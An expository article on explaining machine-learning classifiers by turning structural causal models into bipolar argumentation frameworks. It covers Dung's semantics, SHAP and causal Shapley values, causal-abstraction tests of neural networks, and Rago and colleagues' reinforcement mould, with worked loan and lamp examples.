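# Explaining machine learning models by turning causal models into argumentation frameworks

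## Causal models, argumentation frameworks and why they are combined

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why an automated system produced its output. One approach combines two older formalisms, structural causal models and argumentation frameworks. A structural causal model records how each variable in a system gets its value from other variables, so it can be used to work out what would happen if one of them were changed. An argumentation framework is a graph of arguments that attack or support one another. In *Forging Argumentative Explanations from Causal Models*, Rago, Russo and colleagues (2021) proposed turning causal models into argumentation frameworks. Variables become arguments, and an arrow from cause to effect becomes an attack or a support when it behaves like one in the case at hand. Their example user is a loan applicant who was rejected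 by a classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes) and wants to know which changes might reverse the decision.

### Causal models

A structural causal model, or causal model, is a triple ⟨U, V, E⟩. *Explaining Causal Models with Argumentation* (Rago, Baroni and Toni, 2022) uses this definition, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. U is a finite set of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. V is a finite set of endogenous variables, whose values the model computes. E contains one equation for each endogenous variable, which computes its value from the values of its direct causes, called its parents. Parents may be exogenous or endogenous. The models considered here contain no loops, so no variable can be its own direct or indirect cause. An input assigns a value to every exogenous variable, and the equations then determine the values of all the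 endogenous variables.

A lamp makes about the smallest useful example. Let U contain two variables, *switch* and *power*, let V contain the single variable *lamp*, and let each take the value 1 (on) or 0 (off). The only equation is

lamp = switch ∧ power

where ∧ means "and". Of the four possible inputs, only the one with the switch on and the power on lights the lamp.

The equals sign here works as it does in a programming language, where the right-hand side determines the left and not the reverse. This direction matters for interventions. An intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value, in place of the value its equation gives, and then recomputes whatever depends on it. Pearl's notation for it is *do*. Under do(lamp = 0), the constant 0 replaces the lamp's equation, as if someone had unscrewed the bulb. The switch and the power stay as they were because neither depends on the lamp.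 An exogenous variable has no equation to replace, so setting it just gives it another value. For example, if both inputs are on, setting the switch to 0 turns the lamp off.

Seeing a value and setting it are therefore different things, and a little probability shows how different. Suppose the switch is on half the time, the power is on half the time, and the two are independent. The lamp is then lit a quarter of the time. Anyone who sees it lit can be sure that the switch is on:

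P(switch = 1 | lamp = 1) = 1

Someone who instead forces the lamp to light, say by wiring the bulb to a battery, learns nothing about the switch:

P(switch = 1 | do(lamp = 1)) = 1/2

*A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio, 2026) states that if X causes Y, then P(Y | do(X = x)) differs from P(Y) for at least one value x. Forcing the switch on raises the chance that the lamp is lit from 1/4 to 1/2, so the condition holds from switch to lamp. Forcing the lamp on or off leaves the chance that the switch is on at 1/2, so the condition fails in the other direction. The statistical association between the two is symmetric, so one could not tell from a table of observations alone which of them to change.

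### Argumentation frameworks

The second formalism, from Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), consists of a set of arguments and a relation of attack between them. It leaves out everything else about an argument, including its wording, its premises and who put it forward. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin observe in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics* that this abstraction is why the theory applies so widely, including to logic programming and game theory, and they warn for the same reason against treating it as a complete account of arguing. To apply the theory, someone must first construct the arguments and attacks from some body of knowledge. In the proposal discussed here, that knowledge comes from the causal model.

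Dung's own example has three arguments. Two people whose countries are at war dispute who is blocking negotiations.

- x: "Your government blocks the talks, because it does not recognise mine."
- y: "Yours does not recognise mine either."
- z: "But your government is a terrorist government."

Arguments x and y attack each other because each shifts the blame. Argument z attacks y because it offers a justification for the refusal criticized in y. Which arguments can a reasonable person accept together?

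At the very least the set should be *conflict-free*, meaning that no member attacks another member or itself. A set *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument, and a conflict-free set that defends all its own members is *admissible*. An admissible set that also includes every argument it defends is *complete*. Sets that pass a stated test of this sort go by the name of extensions. Five of the eight possible sets in Dung's example are conflict-free:

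| Set | Admissible? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| empty set | yes, trivially | no: nothing attacks z, so z belongs in |
| {x} | yes: x strikes back at y | no: z is missing |
| {y} | no: y has no answer to z | no |
| {z} | yes | no: z defends x against y, so x belongs in |
| {x, z} | yes | yes |

The only complete extension is {x, z}. The first speaker wins the exchange by having the last word, an everyday principle that Dung set out to formalise.

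An argument attacks itself when its conclusion contradicts one of its own premises. If z attacks itself, it can't belong to any conflict-free set, but it still attacks y, and no other argument attacks z. The framework then has two complete extensions, the empty set and {x}. It has no *stable* extension, an older criterion defined as a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it, because neither x nor y attacks z.

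Caminada's *Semi-Stable Semantics* relaxes that demand. The *range* of a set of arguments is the set together with everything it attacks. A *semi-stable* extension is a complete extension whose range is not strictly contained in the range of any other complete extension. The range of {x} is {x, y} and the range of the empty set is empty, so {x} is semi-stable. Caminada proves that every finite framework has at least one semi-stable extension, and that when a framework has stable extensions, its semi-stable extensions are exactly those. Salgado and colleagues choose this criterion for explanation because it accepts or rejects as many features of a case as the attacks allow.

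A labelling gives the same information in a form that is easier to compute by hand. Each argument is labelled *in*, *out* or *undecided*. An argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out, out exactly when at least one attacker is in, and undecided otherwise. In Dung's original example, z has no attackers, so z is in, y is out and x is in. In the altered example, z is its own only attacker, so labelling it in would require it to be out, and labelling it out would require it to be in. It is therefore undecided, and either x is in and y is out, or x and y are undecided too. Caminada notes that these labellings correspond one to one with the complete extensions. The semi-stable extensions correspond to the labellings with a minimal set of undecided arguments.

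Attacks alone are poorly suited to explanation, because people also want to know what counted in favour of an outcome. A *bipolar argumentation framework* adds a second relation, support, making it a triple of arguments, attacks and supports. Salgado and colleagues give the example of a patient whose sedentary life supports the concern about high blood pressure and whose young age attacks it. Support must be a separate relation here because in an attack-only framework one argument can help another only by attacking its attackers, and a sedentary life does not refute the patient's youth.

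The labels in, out and undecided are also coarse, whereas many quantities that a classifier handles come in degrees. A *gradual semantics* is a rule that instead gives each argument a strength on an ordered scale. For frameworks that contain only attacks, one simple rule gives an argument the strength 1/(1 + s), where s is the sum of its attackers' strengths. Applied to Dung's original three arguments, it gives z a strength of 1, x about 0.73 and y about 0.37. This ranking agrees with the labelling, but x is now weaker than z because y attacks it. In rules for bipolar frameworks, supporters can also raise an argument's strength. Many such rules are possible, and researchers choose among them by the properties they satisfy, for instance that a stronger attacker should never raise its target's strength.

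### What feature scores leave out

The best-known methods for explaining a single prediction, SHAP and LIME, use neither causal models nor argumentation frameworks. *Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Rago, Albini and colleagues, 2020) describes them as *attribution methods*, which assign each feature a value that indicates its contribution to the prediction. LIME generates many slightly altered copies of the case, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, with the nearest copies counting most. The weights in the simple model are the features' scores. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It measures how much the expected prediction changes when a feature's value becomes known, and averages this change over every order in which the features could become known. The resulting scores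 add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the average one. Both methods can work from the classifier's inputs and outputs alone, so they apply to almost any classifier.

The lamp example shows what such scores contain. Suppose the prediction is "lit" and both inputs are on. The actual output is 1 and the average output is 1/4, so the scores divide a difference of 3/4 between the switch and the power. Learning about the switch first raises the expected output from 1/4 to 1/2, and then learning about the power raises it from 1/2 to 1. In the other order, the power adds 1/4 and the switch adds 1/2. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 3/8. If the circuit also has a relay, so that relay = switch ∧ power and lamp = relay, both scores are still 3/8 because the relation between inputs and output has not changed. The scores therefore omit the relay, which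 would matter a good deal to an electrician.

The argumentative approach aims to fill this gap. Rago, Russo and colleagues grant in their 2021 paper that SHAP and LIME are useful and widely applicable, but object that they neglect how a model arrives at its output. A forum post on Bayesian networks (graphs of variables linked by conditional probabilities), *a framework to explain bayesian models*, makes a similar point, saying that the two methods are good at identifying the most important evidence but cannot explain how information travels inside the network. Salgado and colleagues go further and write that post-hoc methods of this kind mainly capture correlations. That seems too strong if the aim is to explain the classifier itself, since LIME, for example, changes the inputs and observes the output. The narrower objection, that these methods neglect how the model reaches its output, is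 better. But it has less force where a model has no intermediate variables worth showing, because a set of signed scores and a set of attacks and supports on the output may then look much alike. Čyras, Rago and colleagues remark in *Argumentative XAI* that SHAP can be read as a way of finding reasons for and against an output.

If feature scores omit the inner workings, one could give the user the causal model itself. Its equations fully describe how the variables affect one another, but a realistic model has many equations, and Rago, Russo and colleagues doubt that a user could always understand these effects or even keep track of them. The graph of influences alone omits too much. Each influence is an arrow from one variable to another whose equation uses it directly, so the graph shows which variables affect which but not how.

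A stairwell light with a switch at each end of the stairs can be wired so that it is on when exactly one switch is up. Its graph has the same shape as the lamp's, with two arrows into one node, but the equation is quite different. The role of each arrow also varies from case to case. Raising the top switch turns the light on if the bottom switch is down, and off if the bottom switch is up. Similarly, during a power cut, the original lamp's graph still has an arrow from the switch, but moving the switch does nothing.

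### The proposal and its history

The proposal is to keep the causal arrows and label each with the role it plays for a given input. The role depends on what would happen to an influence's target if its source took another value while the rest of the input stayed the same. Influences that work like attacks are labelled attacks, those that work like supports are labelled supports, and the rest are dropped. In the stairwell, the top switch attacks the light when the bottom switch is up and supports it when the bottom switch is down. The result is a bipolar framework for one input, which a user can follow from the inputs through any intermediate variables to the output without reading an equation. The values that the causal model has already computed can serve as the strengths of the arguments in a gradual semantics, so no separate rule is needed to produce them.

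Variables can formally be treated as arguments, because an argument in Dung's sense can be anything. Whether people find this helpful is an empirical question. The 2021 and 2022 papers cite social-science research in which people explain things to each other in causal terms and value counterfactual information above probabilities. They also cite user studies of argumentative explanations for other kinds of system. This evidence gives reason to expect the format to work but does not test it, and Rago, Baroni and Toni list user studies of their own explanations as future work.

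Four of the five people who wrote the 2021 paper had earlier written the 2020 paper on Bayesian network classifiers, which uses logical tests to sort influences between variables. The 2021 paper, presented at a workshop on argumentation in Milan that November, gives a general version for causal models and sketches how to apply it to Bayesian and neural classifiers. The 2022 paper, which three of the same people presented at a conference on knowledge representation in Haifa, makes the definitions more precise and proves what the resulting frameworks guarantee. *Explaining classifiers’ outputs with causal models and argumentation*, a journal article by Rago, Russo and colleagues (2023), adds experiments on both types of classifier and claims advantages over a popular existing method. The 2026 paper by Salgado and colleagues, a separate group at the University of Texas at El Paso, instead infers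 the causal graph from data and uses correlations to identify attack and support.

Users of the approach first choose a causal model, and the right choice is not always obvious. Salgado and colleagues mention the danger of a skin-cancer classifier that relies on text in the medical images. Erasing the text would change the classifier's answer but not the patient's disease, so a causal model of the classifier and a causal model of the disease would have different arrows. Users then build the framework with an explanation mould, the set of true-or-false tests that determine which influences count as which relation. Next, they check what the arrows imply about the effect of a change and how closely they match actual causation, meaning what caused this particular outcome. Only then does it make sense to judge the result as an explanation, by whether it corresponds to how the system works and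 whether the person who asked can use it.

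## Choosing the causal model: the classifier, its internal parts or the world

A trained classifier does not come with a causal model, so anyone who wants to explain it with one has to choose the variables and equations. There are three quite different ways to do this.

- An *input–output model* draws an arrow from each input feature straight to the output. The trained classifier is the equation.
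- An *internal model* adds variables for what the system computes on the way, such as the hidden units of a neural network or the concepts that those units encode.
- A *real-world model* keeps the classifier as the equation for the output and adds equations for how the features affect one another outside the computer.

A small loan scorer shows how much can depend on this choice. It has three features, each coded 1 or 0: whether the applicant has a job, whether her income is high, and whether she has missed a payment. Its equation is

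logit = −1.2 + 2·job + 1·income − 1.5·missed payment

The logit can be any number, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) turns it into an approval probability between 0 and 1. The lender approves when this probability is above 0.5. An applicant with a job, a high income and no missed payment, written (1, 1, 0), has a logit of 1.8 and an approval probability of 0.858, so she gets the loan.

### Two answers to one question

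If she had no job, job would change to 0 in the input–output model and the other two features would stay the same. The logit would fall to −0.2 and the probability to 0.450. In a real-world model, suppose income depends entirely on employment, so that income = job. Setting job to 0 then also sets income to 0, and the logit falls to −1.2 and the probability to 0.231.

Both numbers are correct. The first is the score for a form that differs from hers only in the employment box. An auditor needs this number to see how heavily the scorer relies on employment, and so does an applicant whose employment status a clerk entered wrongly. The second is the score she could expect if she really lost her job and then applied again.

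She would be rejected either way, but for other applicants the two models disagree about the decision itself. Take someone with no job, a low income and one missed payment:

| Applicant | Change | Input–output model | Real-world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | none | 0.858 | 0.858 |
| (1, 1, 0) | job set to 0 | 0.450 | 0.231 |
| (1, 1, 0) | income set to 0 | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| (0, 0, 1) | none | 0.063 | 0.063 |
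| (0, 0, 1) | job set to 1 | 0.332 | 0.574 |

Someone using the input–output model to give advice would tell this second applicant that finding a job won't be enough. In the real-world model it is enough, because the job also provides the income. The two models agree in the third row because the added equation runs only from job to income, so setting income to 0 leaves the job in place.

The input–output model's equation is exact and takes no work to obtain. To intervene, one runs the classifier on a changed input. Rago and colleagues use this model in their 2021 paper, connecting every input to every output and treating the classifier as a black box. They leave influences among the inputs or through intermediate variables to future work. The model's drawback is that the resulting framework is only one step deep.

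Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, argues for using a causal model of the world whenever an explanation is meant to guide action. In his example, a bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, and savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. Raising income by 10,000 adds 10,000 to the total directly. It also raises savings by 3,000, which adds another 15,000. An explanation that held savings fixed would include only 10,000 of this 25,000 increase. Many methods hold the other features fixed, which is safe only if no input causes another, a condition that Beckers says "rarely holds".

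In Beckers's example, people with savings above 1,000,000 also take out a safety deposit box, so a classifier trained on past applicants might learn that everyone with a box gets a loan. Beckers finds it absurd to advise applicants to take one out. He is right if the bank still applies its original rule, but if the bank now lets the classifier decide, taking out a box would work. Anyone building a real-world model therefore has to state whether its output variable is the classifier's score or the event that the classifier is meant to predict. In the loan scorer it is the score, so the lender can't learn from 0.450 or 0.231 whether the applicant would repay.

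The main difficulty with real-world models is obtaining them. Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of a deterministic model and concedes that such models are notoriously hard to find. The equation income = job is too simple. If one in five people who lost their job kept a high income, the expected probability after a job loss would be 0.8 × 0.231 + 0.2 × 0.450, or about 0.275. An error in that fraction would make the explanation wrong, and testing the classifier would not reveal it. Researchers can try to find the causal graph in data, but this has its own problems.

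### True to the model or true to the data

The same choice has divided researchers who work on feature scores. At each step of the SHAP calculation except the last, some features are still unknown. The method has to average over their possible values, and the result depends on which values it includes. *Marginal* values are averages over the unknown features as they occur in the whole population. *Conditional* values are averages over only the cases that share the values already known. The two were equal in the lamp example because the switch and the power were independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that they are equal only under such independence.

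Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, defined it with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that it should have been defined with marginal averages. Their example is a classifier with two binary inputs that returns the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, in a population where the two inputs are always equal and each is 1 with probability 1/2. For an input of (1, 1), the output exceeds the average by 1/2. With conditional averages, each feature is credited with 1/4 of this output, although the classifier ignores the second feature, which gets 0 with marginal averages.

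The argument behind the example depends on the difference between a real person's features and the numbers typed into the algorithm. A person's employment may well affect their income, but an experimenter can set each input separately, so typing 0 for job doesn't change the number typed for income. Intervening on some inputs therefore doesn't change the distribution of the others, which is what the marginal average assumes. This is why many papers call marginal values "interventional". The name is confusing because the intervention is on the input–output model, not on the world.

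However, marginal averages can include impossible cases. If applicants have a high income exactly when they have a job, the marginal calculation still scores applicants with a job and a low income, even though none exist. The scorer's training data contained no such applicants, so its output for them may be arbitrary.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the right choice depends on the application, and they support each side with an experiment. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their scores, replaced up to ten of them in that order with the population average, and recorded how far the predicted odds of default fell. The odds fell much faster with rankings from marginal values than with rankings from conditional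 values. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients, then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out.

The loan experiment changes one feature, holds the others fixed and records the model's output. This favours marginal values, because they describe that same intervention. The experiment shows that these values are good at predicting the classifier's response to an edited form, but not that they would help an applicant whose features change together. The gene experiment is limited in a different way, because Chen and colleagues found that marginal values did about as well as conditional ones once they replaced the sparse model with one that itself spreads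 weight over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

Giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use can also be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict five-year mortality from a survey of 25,535 people, without giving it their body mass index. Conditional values still assigned importance to body mass index, because it correlates with waist circumference and other features the model used. They suggest that the same effect could reveal when a classifier relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute its designers excluded.

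But conditional values reflect only correlation. A feature may get credit because it causes another feature, because the other feature causes it, or because both have a common cause. Conditional values can therefore be "true to the data" without being "true to the world", and they are not enough to answer the applicant's question about losing her job.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, try to answer that question by bringing a real-world model into SHAP. They define the expected prediction for a set S of known features as

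v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where f is the classifier. The features in S are *set* to the applicant's values, and the remaining features respond as the real-world model dictates. The rest of the calculation is unchanged, so each feature's score is still its average contribution over all orders.

For the loan scorer, suppose that half of all applicants have a job, that income always equals job, and that half have missed a payment, independently of the rest. Logits are easiest to work with because they add up. The average logit is −0.45 and our first applicant's is 1.8, so the scores must add up to the difference, 2.25. Having no missed payment contributes 0.75 under every method. If job causes income, setting job first raises the expected logit by 1.5, and income then adds nothing. Setting income first raises it by only 0.5, since half the applicants still have no job, and job then adds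 1. Averaging over the two orders gives 1.25 for job and 0.25 for income.

| Method | Job | Income | No missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Conditional | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Causal, if job causes income | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Causal, if income causes job | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The last two rows use the same classifier and data but rank job and income in opposite orders. A causal method should be able to produce this difference, but the difference is also a risk of using one. If a third factor caused both job and income, the causal values would equal the marginal ones.

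Heskes and colleagues also separate direct from indirect effects. Of job's value of 1.25, 1 is direct, through the scorer's coefficient for job, and 0.25 is indirect, through income. Marginal values contain only direct effects, so a root cause that works entirely through other features, such as a genetic marker, has a marginal value of zero.

One real-data example is a model that predicts bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values explain both predictions in nearly the same way, essentially by temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and mild for December. Causal Shapley values, with an assumed causal arrow from season to weather, credit both season and temperature and explain the two days differently.

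The user supplies a partial causal order of the features rather than a full set of equations. For features that the order does not separate, the user also says whether their correlation comes from a common cause or from mutual influence. The method estimates the rest from the data. A variant called *asymmetric* values considers only orders in which causes come before their effects, so it gives root causes all the credit for their indirect effects. Heskes and colleagues point out that this variant can be unstable. For a classifier that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1, each input gets a score of 1/4 when the output is 1. Declaring that the first input precedes the second changes the scores to 0 and 1/2, even though neither input affects the other.

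Janzing and colleagues could repeat their complaint, since causal Shapley values also give credit to features that the classifier ignores. But this credit has a justification, because changing the ignored feature in the world would change the score. Heskes and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether people find such explanations more useful.

Causal Shapley values are also not a causal account of the thing predicted, as an example in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) shows. X causes M, M causes Y, and a model predicts M as the average of X and Y. Y has no effect on M, but calculating from the expected predictions listed in the paper gives Y a score of about 0.19 with plain SHAP and 0.125 with the causal version. The causal score is still above zero because the model uses Y.

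More recent proposals refine the idea. *Causal SHAP* (2025) weighs features by their direct and indirect effects along a causal graph. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) assigns credit to the arrows first, then gives each feature the total credit of its outgoing arrows, which is closer to an argumentation framework. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the model and the data as a source of controversy. Much of the controversy seems to come from not stating which question is being asked. For the loan scorer, "how does the scorer treat this form?" calls for the input–output model, while "what if I lost my job?" calls for the real-world model.

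### Looking inside the network

Both models treat the classifier as a single equation, so they omit its intermediate steps, just as the feature scores omitted the relay in the lamp circuit. One network might first compute 2·job + income, a rough measure of ability to pay, and then subtract an amount for missed payments. Another might combine job and missed payments first and still return the same probabilities. An internal model is useful to people who need to know which steps a network uses, such as an engineer who wants to repair one step without disturbing the others.

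Formally, every network is already a causal model, with one equation per unit. That model is exact but too large for anyone to read. People want a much smaller model that has variables they can name and is still true of the network. Under the theory of *causal abstraction*, the small model is true of the network if each of its variables corresponds to its own group of units and intervening on a variable has the same effect as the matching intervention on its units.

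Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, test this with *interchange interventions*. Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z. To test it:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and copy the hidden values at L. If the hypothesis is right, they encode 4 + 5 = 9.
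3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but paste in the copied values at L.

The small model predicts 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also returns 12, the test succeeds for this pair of inputs. If the test succeeds for every pair, L plays the role of x + y.

For a harder case they used a dataset of sentence pairs full of quantifiers and negations, such as "every baker eats no bread". The task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The labels come from an algorithm that compares matching phrases and combines the results step by step, so the algorithm was an obvious small model to test. BERT, a pretrained language model, reached 88.5% accuracy on the test set after further training on the task. A BiLSTM, an older type of network, trained from scratch, reached 46.3%. The question was whether BERT did better because it had learned something like the algorithm.

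Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly and performed the swap on all one million ordered pairs, for each phrase and many locations. Because they did not expect every swap to succeed, they looked for the largest set of examples within which all swaps succeed and at least one changes the answer. For almost every type of phrase, this set was of significant size for BERT and much smaller for the BiLSTM. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to read information off the hidden values, found the relation between the two object phrases almost everywhere in BERT, but the swaps showed that BERT used it at only a few locations.

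This is good evidence that BERT follows the algorithm part of the time, but it is weaker than the arithmetic example suggests, because the search selected both the location and the sets of examples for how well they fit the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the interpretation is valid only within those sets.

### Can any algorithm fit any network?

Geiger and colleagues swapped whole blocks of hidden values at fixed positions. Later methods allow for a variable that is spread over many units. They pass the hidden values through an invertible function, called an *alignment map*, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and then map back. Training searches for a map that makes the swaps have the effects the small model predicts. Most researchers use linear maps, which are roughly rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

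Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the test is empty. Under five assumptions, some alignment map makes any algorithm for a task fit any network that solves it, with every swap succeeding. They assume that:

- the possible inputs are countable;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer has some state that produces each possible output;
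- the algorithm's steps can be lined up with the network's layers;
- the network solves the task.

A result like this is to be expected. If the hidden values still identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's answer itself and then output hidden values that make the network return that answer. The network then appears to run the algorithm, although the map did the computation.

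The experiments go further than the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. In one task, the network has to say whether two pairs of items match in the same way (both equal or both unequal). With flexible maps, swaps succeeded over 80% of the time on untrained networks with random weights. In another task, a language model has to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Flexible maps reached 100% on language models with random weights, and also fitted the algorithm to trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task. The one exception was an algorithm for the matching task that merely copies its first item, which stayed at about 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were still not flexible enough.

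One reply is to keep the maps linear. In the name task, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only on the fully trained model, so with them the test distinguishes a network that has learned something from one that has not. This assumes that networks encode information linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are encoded in other ways. The theorem also doesn't apply to the simpler swaps of 2021, because they assume that each variable occupies its own set of units.

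Sutter and colleagues themselves raise another reply, which concerns generalisation. The theorem establishes that a perfect map exists, which they describe as a form of extreme overfitting. It does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that the map would work on new inputs. The accuracies above weaken this reply because they come from held-out examples. However, those examples had the same structure as the training examples, so inputs of a new kind would be a more demanding test.

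A third option is to build the small causal model into the network during training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes training a network so that swaps at chosen locations have the effects that a chosen causal model predicts. This avoids searching a trained network for an alignment that fits, but it doesn't help with a classifier that is already in use.

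Internal models can still be useful, but a success rate on its own is uninformative. Anyone who offers an internal model should also report how flexible the alignment map was and the success rate of the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy does equally well, the variables' names describe the alignment map rather than the network.

### Checks before building the framework

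The variables become arguments in the explanation, so the person reading it must understand them. Job and income are easy to understand, but the individual pixels of an image are not, even though an input–output model of an image classifier is exact. A hidden unit needs a name supported by the kind of evidence just described.

Rago and colleagues also require each variable's values to have an order, because their tests for attack and support depend on what happens when a variable goes up or down. Numbers and yes-or-no features meet this requirement, but the purpose of a loan (a car, a house, a wedding) has no natural order. It can be split into several yes-or-no variables, but the classifier may then be given a loan that is for a car and a house at once. The order of a hidden unit's values can be arbitrary. If a unit represents ability to pay, a network that stores the same quantity with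 a minus sign works just as well, but two supports on the path through that unit would become two attacks.

Finally, the model must not contain cycles. Feed-forward networks have none, so neither do input–output or internal models of them. First attempts at real-world models often do contain cycles. Heskes and colleagues mention obesity and sleep apnoea, each of which makes the other worse. They can still compute scores by treating the two as a group in equilibrium, but a group has no separate equations from which to draw arrows. The modeller can remove the cycle by merging the two variables into one, or by splitting them by date, so that obesity this year affects sleep apnoea next year.

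## Building the framework from the causal model, step by step

Once someone has chosen a causal model, most of the remaining work is mechanical. Rago and colleagues (2022) build a separate argumentation framework for each input u, in five steps.

1. *Draw the influence graph.* Its nodes are all the variables, exogenous and endogenous. An influence runs from W₁ to W₂ whenever W₁ is a parent of W₂.
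2. *Choose an explanation mould* {c₁, …, cₘ}. Each cᵢ is a test that takes an input and an influence and returns true or false. There is one test for each relation that the framework should have.
3. *Test every influence* for the input u.
4. *Keep the influences that pass.* Those that pass c₁ form the relation R₁, those that pass c₂ form R₂, and so on. The rest drop out.
5. *Choose which variables to show.* These form the set of arguments A, and only arrows with both ends in A remain.

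The result is the framework ⟨A, R₁, …, Rₘ⟩. The influence graph is the same for every input, but which influences pass the tests can depend on the input, so two loan applicants can get different frameworks from the same model.

Step 2 determines what the explanation can express. A mould with one test yields one kind of arrow, and a mould with two can yield a bipolar framework. Rago and colleagues do not prescribe a language for writing the tests. In the 2021 version, they treat the choice of mould as specific to the user, because people differ in which kinds of influence they understand and accept. Russo, in *Argumentation for Interactive Causal Discovery*, describes moulds as templates for explanations with desirable properties. In the 2020 paper on Bayesian network classifiers, Rago and colleagues call such a set of tests an explanation kit. Whoever builds the explanations has to choose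 the mould in advance and use it for all inputs. Otherwise, a lender could switch moulds between applicants and show each of them whichever explanation made the decision look best.

Step 5 can break an explanation. If a variable passes on its influence through a second variable and the builder hides the second one, the arrows into and out of it disappear and nothing replaces them. The 2020 definition guards against this by requiring a path of arrows from every variable shown to the output being explained. The 2022 definition doesn't require such a path, but a builder can ensure one by following the surviving arrows backwards from the output and showing only the variables reached.

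### Property inversion

The definition of a mould allows any true-or-false test, so it doesn't show how to find a good one. Rago and colleagues take their test from research on gradual semantics, the rules that assign strengths to arguments. *Weighted Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, by Amgoud and Ben-Naim, sets out twelve principles for judging such rules. One of them, bi-variate reinforcement, concerns two arguments, a and b, that have the same basic strength and the same attackers and supporters, except that each also has one attacker and one supporter of its own. If a's own attacker is no stronger than b's, and a's own supporter is no weaker than b's, then a must end up at least as strong as b.

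Researchers normally use a principle like this to test a semantics. They use the semantics to compute the strengths in a given graph and count any violation against it. The rule 1/(1 + s), which gave Dung's three arguments their strengths, satisfies the principle. When the strength of an argument's only attacker rises from 0.5 to 1, the argument's own strength falls from 0.67 to 0.5. Amgoud and Ben-Naim find that QuAD, an older semantics for bipolar graphs, violates a strict form of the principle, and they construct a new semantics that satisfies all twelve principles.

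Property inversion uses the principle in reverse, to derive the graph from the strengths. Rago and colleagues treat the values in the causal model as strengths that a hidden gradual semantics has produced. An influence becomes an attack if the target's value responds to its source as an argument's strength should respond to an attacker, and a support if it responds as a strength should respond to a supporter. They compare this with earlier work by Potyka, who used the computation inside a neural network as a gradual semantics.

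The inverted principle differs slightly from the original. Amgoud and Ben-Naim compare two arguments in one graph, whereas the inverted version compares one variable before and after an intervention. It also has no basic strengths and changes one source at a time.

The finished framework always satisfies the inverted principle, because the builder draws arrows only where it holds. The principle therefore defines the arrows, and satisfying it is not evidence that people will find them helpful. Rago and colleagues consider reinforcement intuitive in explanations, which is plausible, but inverting another principle would have produced another mould in the same way.

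### The reinforcement mould

For a single influence, let w be the source's value for the input u, and let T(x) be the target's value after an intervention sets the source to x, with the rest of the input unchanged. T(w) is then the target's actual value. The reinforcement mould has one test for attack and one for support, each with three conditions.

| Condition | Attack | Support |
|---|---|---|
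| 1. For every x > w | T(x) ≤ T(w) | T(x) ≥ T(w) |
| 2. For every x < w | T(x) ≥ T(w) | T(x) ≤ T(w) |
| 3. For at least one of these x | the inequality is strict | the inequality is strict |

The source attacks the target if raising the source never raises the target, lowering the source never lowers the target, and at least one of these changes to the source changes the target. The source supports the target if raising the source never lowers the target, lowering the source never raises the target, and at least one of these changes to the source changes the target. A bipolar framework built with this mould is a reinforcement explanation.

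The third condition excludes influences that have no effect. During a power cut, for example, flipping a lamp's switch leaves the lamp off, so T(1) = T(0). Equal values satisfy both ≤ and ≥, so the switch meets the first two conditions for both attack and support. Without the third condition, the framework would show the switch both attacking and supporting the lamp. The third condition prevents any influence from being both, because the two sets of inequalities can hold together only if the target never changes.

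One effective value is enough to meet the third condition. The strict form of Amgoud and Ben-Naim's principle instead requires any strengthening of a supporter to strengthen the target, unless the target is already at full strength. Suppose a credit score rises with income up to 50,000 and then stays level, and an applicant earns 60,000. A pay rise would not change her score, but a large enough pay cut would lower it. Under the reinforcement mould, her income supports the score. A mould based on the strict principle would produce no arrow, because some increases have no effect, and the explanation would leave out the effect of her income, which she might well want to know about.

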